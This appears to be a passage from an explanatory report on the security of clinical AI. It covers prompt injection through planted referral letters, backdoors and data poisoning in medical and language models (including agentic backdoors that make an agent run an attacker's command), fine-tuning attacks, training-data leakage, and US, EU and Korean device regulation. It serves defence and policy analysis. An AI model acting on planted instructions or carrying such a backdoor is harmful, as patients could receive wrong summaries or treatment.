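Few of these experiments involve current products. The three flagship models in the thalidomide test date from 2025, and MPIB's models are older. Kearns tested the newest commercial model in the group, GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from March 2026. In the original application, 30% to 35% of attacks through data fields and retrieved records succeeded against it, so newer models are not automatically immune. The largest models of late 2026 might do much better or worse, so a hospital that plans to use one has to test it.

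The inputs may be unrealistic too. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tried to confuse medical language models. Only 11 used inputs that a clinician could plausibly enter in ordinary work. Three used a mix of plausible and implausible inputs, and 19 used implausible ones, including the oncology study and an earlier paper by Lee, Jun and colleagues on injected medical advice.

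This criticism is weaker when applied to security, because in 15 of the 19 cases the reviewers objected that the test involved deception that wouldn't arise in a real clinical exchange. Their definition excludes attackers almost by design, which makes sense for judging how a tool copes with incomplete notes or a patient's faulty memory. The reviewers recommend using both kinds of test. They also left out studies that only tested summarising, which is much of what the record assistant does.

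The attacks that most easily got past the defences looked like ordinary medical writing, such as a specialist team's opinion or a physician's note. A hospital that tests only with crude commands to ignore previous instructions will probably overestimate its security. Exam questions are also much shorter than real records, where a planted sentence might have less effect among hundreds of others or might be harder for a defence to find. A better test of the record assistant would put the planted sentences into full-length records, in letters that copy the format and tone of those the hospital normally receives from clinics.

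## Can training data be corrupted, or patient data leak from a model?

A referral letter with a planted instruction affects summaries of one patient. But if the hospital later trains a model on its records, the letter becomes training data. Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Training on records also creates a privacy risk, because people who can use the finished model may be able to learn about the patients whose records were used.

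### How a backdoor gets into a model

Some poisoning makes a model worse in general or teaches it a false fact. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Suppose somebody adds a few hundred pneumonia X-rays to the training set of a model that reads X-rays, each with a small white square in one corner and the label "healthy". Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its answers closer to the labels. The square always appears with "healthy", so the model can reduce its errors by learning that link. It still reads ordinary X-rays correctly, but anyone who can put the square on a scan can hide a case of pneumonia.

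Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the test images don't contain the square. A bigger test set doesn't help, and a tester looking for the backdoor would have to guess the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks on four clinical language models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. A falsely low estimate of that risk could delay urgent treatment.

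Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) put a white patch on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small classifier on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier classified new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never classified images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had no patch.

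Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. A stripped-down version is

bad behaviour = a × task + b × trigger,

where "task" and "trigger" are 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data show only that a + b = 1, and training tends to give most of the weight to the task. The clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. They push a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1, so the trigger starts to work by itself.

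The same thing happened with language models. In one experiment, the poisoned data were 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and training on them alone had no effect. When the model was trained on these lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the trigger, a particular first name.

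A hospital that buys data from several suppliers might test each batch separately. These results suggest that a batch could pass that test and still create a backdoor in a model trained on the combined data, so the hospital should test that model as well.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in The Pile, a popular public dataset of training text (summarized by AHRQ, a US government agency, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm and that common benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

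That share, 0.001% of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), is still a million tokens. Harmful completions rose by a fairly modest 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's statements against a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

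In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as its training dataset grows. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Researchers used to describe the size of an attack as a share of the training data, which wrongly suggests that larger datasets are safer.

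The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger is meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned the initial training text of small models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was tested 32 times on each prompt. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, it issued the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally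 in a user's request, and for 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3%).

The attack was much less effective with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish, but that number probably doesn't apply to attacks in general. However, the 1.4% comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, though they tested none near the size of current commercial models.

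The share of poisoned data matters more when the attacker only wants to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much less accurately poisoned models predict clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was roughly

Δ ≈ C × sᵃ,

where s is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Adding clean data lowers s, so dilution should protect better against general damage than against a backdoor.

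### Fine-tuning attacks on medical models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in the hospital's style. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful answers about real patient notes, then measured how often the models gave certain recommendations.

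| Model | Fine-tuning data | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Clean | 99.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | Poisoned | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Clean | 100% | 5.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Poisoned | 12.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Clean | 88.6% | 1.5% | 23.9% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Poisoned | 2.5% | 74.1% | 84.6% |

Scores on three medical question sets changed much less. GPT-4o's largest drop was 6.5 percentage points, on a set of questions about research papers. Chance would not easily explain a drop that large, but the clean models' scores on the same set differed by up to 6.1 points. A hospital that saw only one model's score could not tell that someone had poisoned the model.

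The attack has no secret trigger, though, so a few dozen questions about vaccines would expose it. Its success also rose steadily with the share of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned models with a trigger. These results don't necessarily conflict. Clean examples directly contradict an attempt to change the advice for every patient, but not a backdoor, because they never contain the trigger.

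Yang, Jin and colleagues also found that poisoned fine-tuning left unusually large values among the model's added parameters. Shrinking these values reduced the attack's success rate on X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but it helped less with other tasks.

Asking a model directly about a fact can miss poisoning too. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a city in a game. False choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true statements.

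In a test with less false training data, the smallest model showed the opposite mismatch. It changed from the right city to the false one in 63 games, but in 26 of these it still favoured the right answer when asked directly. The experiment wasn't medical, but it suggests that testers should check the record assistant's summaries and draft prescriptions as well as its answers to factual questions.

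### Eight hypothetical attacks on health care

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) applied the findings of 41 security studies to eight attack scenarios. Abtahi makes clear in Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that all eight are hypothetical, and does not suggest that such attacks are already happening.

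| Target | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence in scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model for clinical advice | Insider who can rate its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model shared by several hospitals | One compromised hospital | Over a year | Medium |
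| Records written by an AI note-writer | Organised group of fake patients | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Insider with access to past records | Over a year | Low |
| Commercial model used by many hospitals | Hostile state, vendor's employee or competitor | Over a year | Medium |

The detection times are expert estimates. Abtahi and colleagues gave no scenario a high confidence rating, which requires direct support from studies relevant to health care.

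Abtahi and colleagues summarise the security studies as showing that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a system, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. It is doubtful how far these figures apply to hospitals. For systems that read medical images, they give a success rate of 70% to 95%, but the experiments mostly used standard collections of everyday photographs, with only some medical images. The experiments for clinical documentation used general language datasets. Researchers can also choose both the poisoned examples and their labels, while a hospital employee may control only one of the two.

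The rates count only inputs that contain the trigger. If an attack works on 70% of these and 1 patient in 1,000 has the trigger, it affects 7 patients in 10,000. An attacker could harm more people by choosing a common trigger, such as an age group, but the errors would then be easier to find in the hospital's statistics.

In the AI note-writer scenario, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. The AI accurately records what they say. When the health system later trains a model on its records, the model learns to treat heart symptoms described in a certain way as harmless. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000. The attacker doesn't have to break into a computer, because the false information enters through ordinary appointments.

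Hundreds of people would have to keep the plan secret, and the attacker couldn't check whether it was working or know how the hospital would select its training data. The recruits' normal blood tests and heart traces would also be in their records, so the model might learn to rely on those instead. For tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often more pressing than poisoning. Planting a single letter also takes much less effort than recruiting hundreds of people.

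Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law can delay the detection of poisoning. To notice the staged visits, someone would have to compare records from many patients. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restrict such analysis, and many hospitals avoid it because they fear breaking the rules. Hospitals may also need evidence of wrongdoing to justify an investigation, even though they can only get that evidence by investigating.

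But Abtahi and colleagues accept that both laws allow some processing for health care operations and security, and they call the obstacles operational rather than insurmountable. A hospital with legal grounds to pool records for training probably also has a good case for checking them for tampering. The claim is more convincing when several hospitals train a model together, because none of them can inspect the others' records.

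The proposed defence is to run several different models and investigate when they start to disagree about one group of patients. Nobody has tested this in a clinic. It could expose a problem with one vendor's model, but it would work less well against the staged visits if all the models had learned from the same records.

### How a model can reveal its training data

A model has memorised a record if it has learned details that it could not have learned from other patients. The fact that penicillin can cause a rash does not count, because a model can learn it from many patients. But a model may have memorised a discharge letter if it can supply the patient's diagnosis when given only the first half, unless the diagnosis was easy to guess from that half. Getting a model to reproduce memorised details is called extraction. Developers can test for it by adding invented patients to the training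 data and then trying to make the trained model repeat their details.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If all the training records came from an HIV clinic, membership reveals that the person was a patient there. The attack can work even on models that return only a score, because models often give slightly more confident scores for records they were trained on. To check for this, an attacker can train similar models with and without the record and see which group the real model resembles. Chang and colleagues point out that researchers commonly assume the attacker knows the model's design and has similar data.

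Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in the training data whom the attack correctly identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people outside the training data whom it wrongly identifies as members. Overall accuracy can hide serious leaks. Suppose two attackers each examine 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members:

- One recognises 100 members with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. This attack is right 50.25% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.
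- The other is right about 60% of each group but is never more confident about one person than another.

The second attack is more accurate, but it can't establish much about any individual, while the first has exposed 100 patients. The difference is clear at a very low false-positive rate. At 0.1%, the first attack has a true-positive rate of about 1.1%, compared with only 0.15% for the second.

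A low FPR also matters because most people are not in the training data, so false matches can outnumber true ones. If 1 person in 100 is in the data, more than 90% of matches at an FPR of 10% will be false, even if the attack finds every member. An assessor should therefore ask for the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or lower, and distrust privacy claims based on average accuracy.

### Differential privacy

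Testing a model with known attacks doesn't rule out a better attack. Differential privacy limits what any attacker could learn from the model. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one patient's data. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair and every set S of possible models. In other words, one patient's data can change the probability of any result only by a limited amount. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit.

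The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S contain all the models that would lead the attacker to say "this patient was in the training data". If D includes the patient, the probability on the left is the TPR. If D′ leaves the patient out, the probability on the right is the FPR. So

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR |
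|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models that would make the attacker say "not a member" gives a limit of 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful in practice. When ε is this high, the evidence of privacy has to come from attack tests instead of the guarantee. A high ε doesn't prove that a model leaks, because real attacks may succeed much less often than the limit allows.

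Assessors also need to know whether ε applies to each patient or to each document. If a developer protects each note with ε = 1 and a patient has five notes, the guarantee for the patient weakens to ε = 5. The highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% then rises from 0.27% to about 15%.

Developers usually provide differential privacy by limiting how much each patient can influence a training step and then adding random noise. This can make the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases. Suppose each patient can contribute at most 1 unit to a step, and the noise is typically about 5 units. The noise hardly affects a pattern shared by 500 patients, which can contribute up to 500 units, but it may hide a pattern shared by only two patients, which can contribute at most 2.

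More training steps average out some of the noise, but each step raises ε. A larger dataset helps more if it contains enough patients with the rare disease. Average accuracy might barely change while the model gets much worse at finding that disease, so developers should report the loss of accuracy separately for rare conditions and small patient groups.

Abtahi and colleagues include differential privacy among their defences against poisoning. It limits the influence of one poisoned record, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. For 250 records, ε is 250 times as large, so a model with ε = 1 for each patient has no meaningful guarantee against an attack of that size.

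### Federated learning

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends back an updated model, and the process repeats. This avoids creating one large database that someone could steal, and each hospital keeps control of its records.

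But the changes depend on the patients' data. Take a simple model that uses a patient's age and test results, x, to calculate a probability of disease, p. If y is 1 for a patient who has the disease and 0 for one who doesn't, the basic training signal (the gradient) is

(p − y) × x.

If a hospital sent this signal for a single patient, it would be sending the patient's data multiplied by one number. The model usually also has a constant term, whose signal is p − y, so the coordinator could divide the rest of the signal by that number to recover x. Averaging over hundreds of patients makes this much harder, but keeping records inside the hospital doesn't by itself keep their contents private. The finished model can also memorise records, as it could if all the data had been in one place.

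Hospitals can add the noise that differential privacy requires. They can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the combined changes from all the hospitals. However, secure aggregation makes it harder to find a hospital that sends poisoned changes.

In one of Abtahi and colleagues' examples, 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 samples each, and one hospital's share includes 250 poisoned samples, only 0.025% of the total. The main defence they recommend for federated learning is to use averaging methods that limit the influence of unusual contributions. They also report that attackers can get past these methods by keeping poisoned changes within the normal range. Each hospital can test the shared model on its own patients before using it, which should reveal a general loss of accuracy but would probably miss a backdoor.

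## What evidence of security must manufacturers give regulators?

Those who run attack tests usually don't share the results. Regulators can demand some of this evidence before a manufacturer sells a product, but only if the law treats the product as a medical device. The demands differ between countries.

### US law on "cyber devices"

Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required applications to sell a "cyber device" to include security information. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that includes software the applicant validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

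The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly. A USB port or Bluetooth is enough, even if the manufacturer never meant the device to go online. The FDA is likely to count any device with software that can be updated, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device "select updates" guidance*. That would include almost every AI device.

The applicant has three main duties:

- Submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
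- Maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches. Critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible, and other unacceptable ones need patches on a regular cycle.
- Provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the product's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

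The FDA treats security as part of deciding whether a device is safe and effective. The law doesn't define reasonable assurance, and the FDA has not set a numerical threshold for it. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In one FDA example, new alarm software for a nursing station carries more risk than the older product because it lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If the manufacturer can't supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent and refuse clearance.

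The law mostly doesn't affect devices already on the market. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it doesn't cover applications made before its start date, but it applies if the manufacturer later changes the device in a way that needs a new review. So a hospital could still be using an image reader cleared in 2021 whose manufacturer never had to submit an SBOM.

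### Required and recommended documents

The FDA describes the security evidence it wants from manufacturers in its final guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February. The guidance replaced a June 2025 version, mainly to match new quality-system rules based on the international standard ISO 13485, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*. Innolitics, a consultancy, provides a transcript of the full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

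| Evidence | Status for a cyber device | What the FDA wants it to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for vulnerabilities after sale | Required | Who monitors for flaws, how often the manufacturer tests, and how quickly patches reach users |
| SBOM | Required | All components; the FDA also recommends listing when support for each one ends |
| Threat model | Recommended | Risks across the whole system, from suppliers to disposal, with the assumptions stated |
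| Security risk assessment | Recommended | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and which remaining risks the manufacturer accepts |
| Architecture views | Recommended | Diagrams and text that trace data, code and commands through the system |
| Test reports | Recommended | Evidence that the protections work, and the results of attempts to break them |

The threat model should cover more than the device. For example, the FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay its traffic. Under that assumption, an image reader that accepts any scan arriving from the right network address would accept scans the attacker had altered.

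The FDA asks for at least four kinds of architecture view. For a cloud-based image reader, the global view would show the scanner, the workstation, the cloud server and every connection between them. The multi-patient harm view would cover attacks that affect many patients at once, such as replacing the model on the server that all the hospitals use. The update view would show how a new software version gets from the manufacturer to the hospital. Security use case views would cover individual functions, such as sending a result back to the radiologist.

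Testing should include malformed inputs, combinations of vulnerabilities, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The FDA asks who did the penetration testing, how independent they were of the developers, what they covered, how long they spent and what they found. If an outside company did the work, the manufacturer should submit the original report instead of a summary.

The FDA also wants a security risk assessment separate from the safety assessment under ISO 14971. It says that manufacturers can't estimate the probability of a cyber incident from past data, so they should assess how exploitable a weakness is. This answers part of Jung and Son's complaint that safety standards filter out security threats, although the FDA is still concerned with risks to safety and effectiveness.

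A manufacturer may legally leave out a recommended document and offer other evidence, but it must still show reasonable assurance. The FDA puts electronic 510(k) applications on hold if the cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or relevant attachments. Jung and Son say that, in practice, manufacturers have to follow the guidance to get authorisation. This is probably slightly overstated, since the FDA explicitly allows alternatives, but few manufacturers would want to risk a product launch by relying on them.

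### AI-specific threats

The February guidance applies to AI devices but contains little about attacks on models. The FDA covered those attacks in separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft's cybersecurity section lists data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Model inversion means using a model's answers to reconstruct information about its training data.

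Overfitting, bias and drift can occur without an attacker. A model can drift, for example, because a hospital buys a new scanner. These problems can still matter for security, since an overfitted model has learned too much about individual training records and may be easier to attack with membership inference. Prompt injection isn't on the list, although it is probably the most pressing threat to a tool that reads letters and messages.

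AAMI, which published the technical report TIR57, gives a more detailed list in its newer report CR515:2025. The list describes 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, including tampering with a model's outputs and compromised machine-learning libraries. The FDA has recognised the report. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" since then in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, including about poisoning. This is one law firm's impression of its own clients, but it suggests that the draft already affects reviews.

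The draft was still not final in October 2026. The FDA had put it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, to be finished if resources allowed. It is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI. It asked for public views in a discussion paper in August 2026 (FDA, 2026) and received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

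### Retraining and earlier evidence

Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after the FDA has authorised it. A predetermined change control plan lets them do this without a new application each time. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what could go wrong, and the FDA reviews it with the original application. A change outside the plan may still need a new application. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices dates from August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective and that the plans include performance requirements.

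If retraining changes only the model's parameters, earlier tests of encryption, logins and the update process should still apply. Earlier tests of how the model behaves under attack no longer apply, because retraining could change how it responds to an altered scan, what it has memorised, or whether it contains a backdoor.

Suppose a manufacturer wants 95% confidence that a particular attack fools its image reader less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the manufacturer must test about 3,000 altered scans without the attack succeeding once, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A manufacturer that retrains its model every three months would have to repeat the test four times a year. That is feasible if the test is automated, but a plan that requires only ordinary accuracy tests would omit it, and those tests usually miss backdoors.

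The FDA's February guidance may make this problem worse. When a change does need a new application, the manufacturer can submit much less security evidence if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of the FDA's examples is an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity the same. This is sensible for a change to an ordinary formula, such as correcting a dose calculation, but retraining a model on poisoned data also fits the description. The new SBOM could be identical to the old one, because the software components would be the same.

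The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could ask for more evidence. Jung and Son propose including the manufacturer's threat model in the change control plan. The plan could then specify which attack tests the manufacturer must repeat after retraining, and which results would require a new review.

### The European Union and Korea

Manufacturers' cybersecurity duties under the EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests come from the general safety and performance requirements, as neither regulation has a chapter on cybersecurity. The Medical Device Coordination Group interprets these requirements in its guidance. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices have to satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, and usually do so through the ISO 14971 risk management process.

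The EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks than section 524B, which doesn't mention AI. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. But the Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate either.

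When adopted in 2024, the Act was due to apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer planning a European launch should therefore check which date is in force.

Other EU laws overlap with these rules. The GDPR covers patients' data, and the NIS2 Directive sets security duties for providers of important services, which can include hospitals and manufacturers. Jung and Son found that device guidance refers to such laws but doesn't build their requirements into the process manufacturers follow for a device. One company may therefore have a security team working on NIS2 and a safety team working on the device file, with little contact between them.

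Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety uses a checklist that covers identification, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, response to incidents and availability. A manufacturer must justify leaving out any item it thinks doesn't apply. The ministry tells manufacturers of AI devices to add or select suitable security requirements, but its guideline doesn't specify any that are unique to AI.

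Korea also published a guideline for generative AI devices in January 2025, well before the FDA's discussion paper. It tells manufacturers to follow the general security guideline and recommends identifying threats unique to generative AI. The hazards it lists are mostly ordinary failures, such as made-up answers, biased data and overconfident users. A manufacturer could address all of them without considering attacks such as an instruction planted in a letter.

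### Reports of harm and reports of vulnerabilities

Jung and Son's main finding is that, in all three places, the duty to report problems to the device regulator after a product goes on sale depends largely on harm to patients. Reports of vulnerabilities and near misses often go to cybersecurity agencies or stay with the manufacturer.

| | Reports of harm | Reports of cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|
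| United States | Mandatory for deaths and serious injuries | No separate duty to tell the FDA |
| European Union | Mandatory for serious incidents, including those that might have led to death or serious deterioration | Mandatory under NIS2 for certain organisations, but not as reports about a device |
| Korea | Mandatory for serious adverse events | Mandatory for "electronic intrusion" into digital medical devices |

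Korea is a partial exception. Manufacturers there must report electronic intrusions to the ministry, health care providers and users, even if nobody is injured. The definition covers acts such as hacking and denial-of-service attacks that affect a device's safety, efficacy or performance. But incidents that start outside the device are reported to a different agency, and Jung and Son found no system that connects the two kinds of report.

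For some near misses, the gap is narrower than Jung and Son suggest. The EU's definition includes incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, and US manufacturers also have to report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. If a planted instruction made a regulated AI tool leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary, and a nurse noticed in time, the incident could be reportable in both the EU and the US.

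But the nurse would probably report it as a software error. The regulator would receive one more report of a bad summary and have no reason to look for an attacker. If a security researcher found the same weakness in a test, the report would go through the manufacturer's disclosure procedure, perhaps with help from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The two organisations might not realise that both reports describe the same problem.

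The gap is as wide as Jung and Son say for data theft and for weaknesses that nobody has exploited. The FDA's guidance describes routine patches for lesser vulnerabilities as not reducing a risk to health, which suggests that manufacturers needn't report them as device corrections. This reduces paperwork, but the FDA may not see a pattern of small flaws across many products.

Jung and Son want hospitals to report security incidents to the national cybersecurity agency and to work with the manufacturer to flag conditions that fall outside the device's change control plan. This seems worth trying. They compared ten official documents but did not count incidents or interview anyone, so their study can't show how often the current arrangement delays a fix.

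### Clinical AI outside device law

Much clinical AI never goes through this process. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* points out that the FDA's draft guidance on AI applies only to software that legally counts as a device. In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from that category, including administrative software and some clinical decision-support tools. A decision-support tool is excluded only if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, is meant for professionals, and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations.

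The FDA used to object to clinical decision support software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. Since January 2026, it no longer enforces device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

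The record assistant could be on both sides of the line:

| Function | Probable position in US device law |
|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Outside, as administrative software |
| Summarising the record for a doctor | Outside, if the doctor can check the basis |
| Recommending a treatment to a doctor | Outside or not enforced, if it meets the conditions |
| Telling patients what their results mean | Possibly a device, because the exemption for decision support covers only tools for professionals |

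If the last function made part of the product a cyber device, section 524B would also cover "related systems", which the FDA takes to include a product's non-device functions. Otherwise the vendor might not have to give the FDA any security evidence. An image reader that receives scans from one machine would need a threat model and an SBOM, while an assistant that reads outside letters and can call three other services might need neither. Privacy law would still apply to both.

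The exemption for decision support also relies on the doctor to catch errors. A doctor can question a strange drug recommendation when the tool shows its reasons, but is much less likely to notice that a planted instruction has removed an allergy from a summary, because doctors use summaries to avoid reading the full record.

Hospitals that build their own models are another difficult case. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants neither to regulate these models as commercial devices nor to leave them unregulated.

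### Does compliance show security?

In October 2019 the FDA warned about URGENT/11, a group of vulnerabilities in a communications component used in many medical devices. A manufacturer that keeps the required SBOM up to date can search for such a component and learn the same day which of its products contain it. Without an SBOM, engineers may have to examine each product while attackers already know about the flaw.

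A threat model also requires the manufacturer to state its assumptions, which a reviewer can then challenge. If the manufacturer assumes every scan comes from a trustworthy source, the FDA can ask about discs from outside clinics. Inspectors can also look at security later. The FDA's new inspection manual, in effect since February 2026, has a section on security, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026).

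The argument against relying on compliance is that most of this evidence describes what the manufacturer did, rather than how well the device resists attack. The FDA recommends penetration testing but sets no pass mark, and manufacturers propose their own criteria for accepting risk. A team could spend two weeks attacking an image reader's network ports and find nothing serious, without testing the device on an altered scan. The manufacturer would have test results, a threat model and an SBOM, but nobody would know whether a change of one grey level per pixel could make the device miss a tumour.

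This criticism is fair for attacks on the model but overstated for the whole system. The FDA asks for findings as well as procedures, and it can refuse a device if the findings are bad. The documents probably improve security against known flaws in ordinary software, because the manufacturer has to look for those flaws and plan how to patch them. But there is little direct evidence of this. Jung and Son leave it to future research whether building security into manufacturers' quality systems speeds up their response to incidents.

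False documents can also expose a manufacturer to the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from companies that make false claims for federal payment and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. A whistleblower alleged that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, ignored vulnerabilities in its products and so misled federal agencies that paid for them. Illumina settled with the Department of Justice. *From Vulnerability to Violation*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the case relied on the FDA's older quality-system rules and not on section 524B. However, section 524B gives prosecutors more explicit security duties to cite.

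The threat of such a case gives manufacturers a good reason not to claim protections they don't have, but less reason to run difficult tests. A company that never tested its system on altered scans can truthfully report that it knows of no weakness to them. A regulator could fix this by requiring applicants to report how often specified attacks succeed against the version they intend to sell, and to report this again after each retraining.

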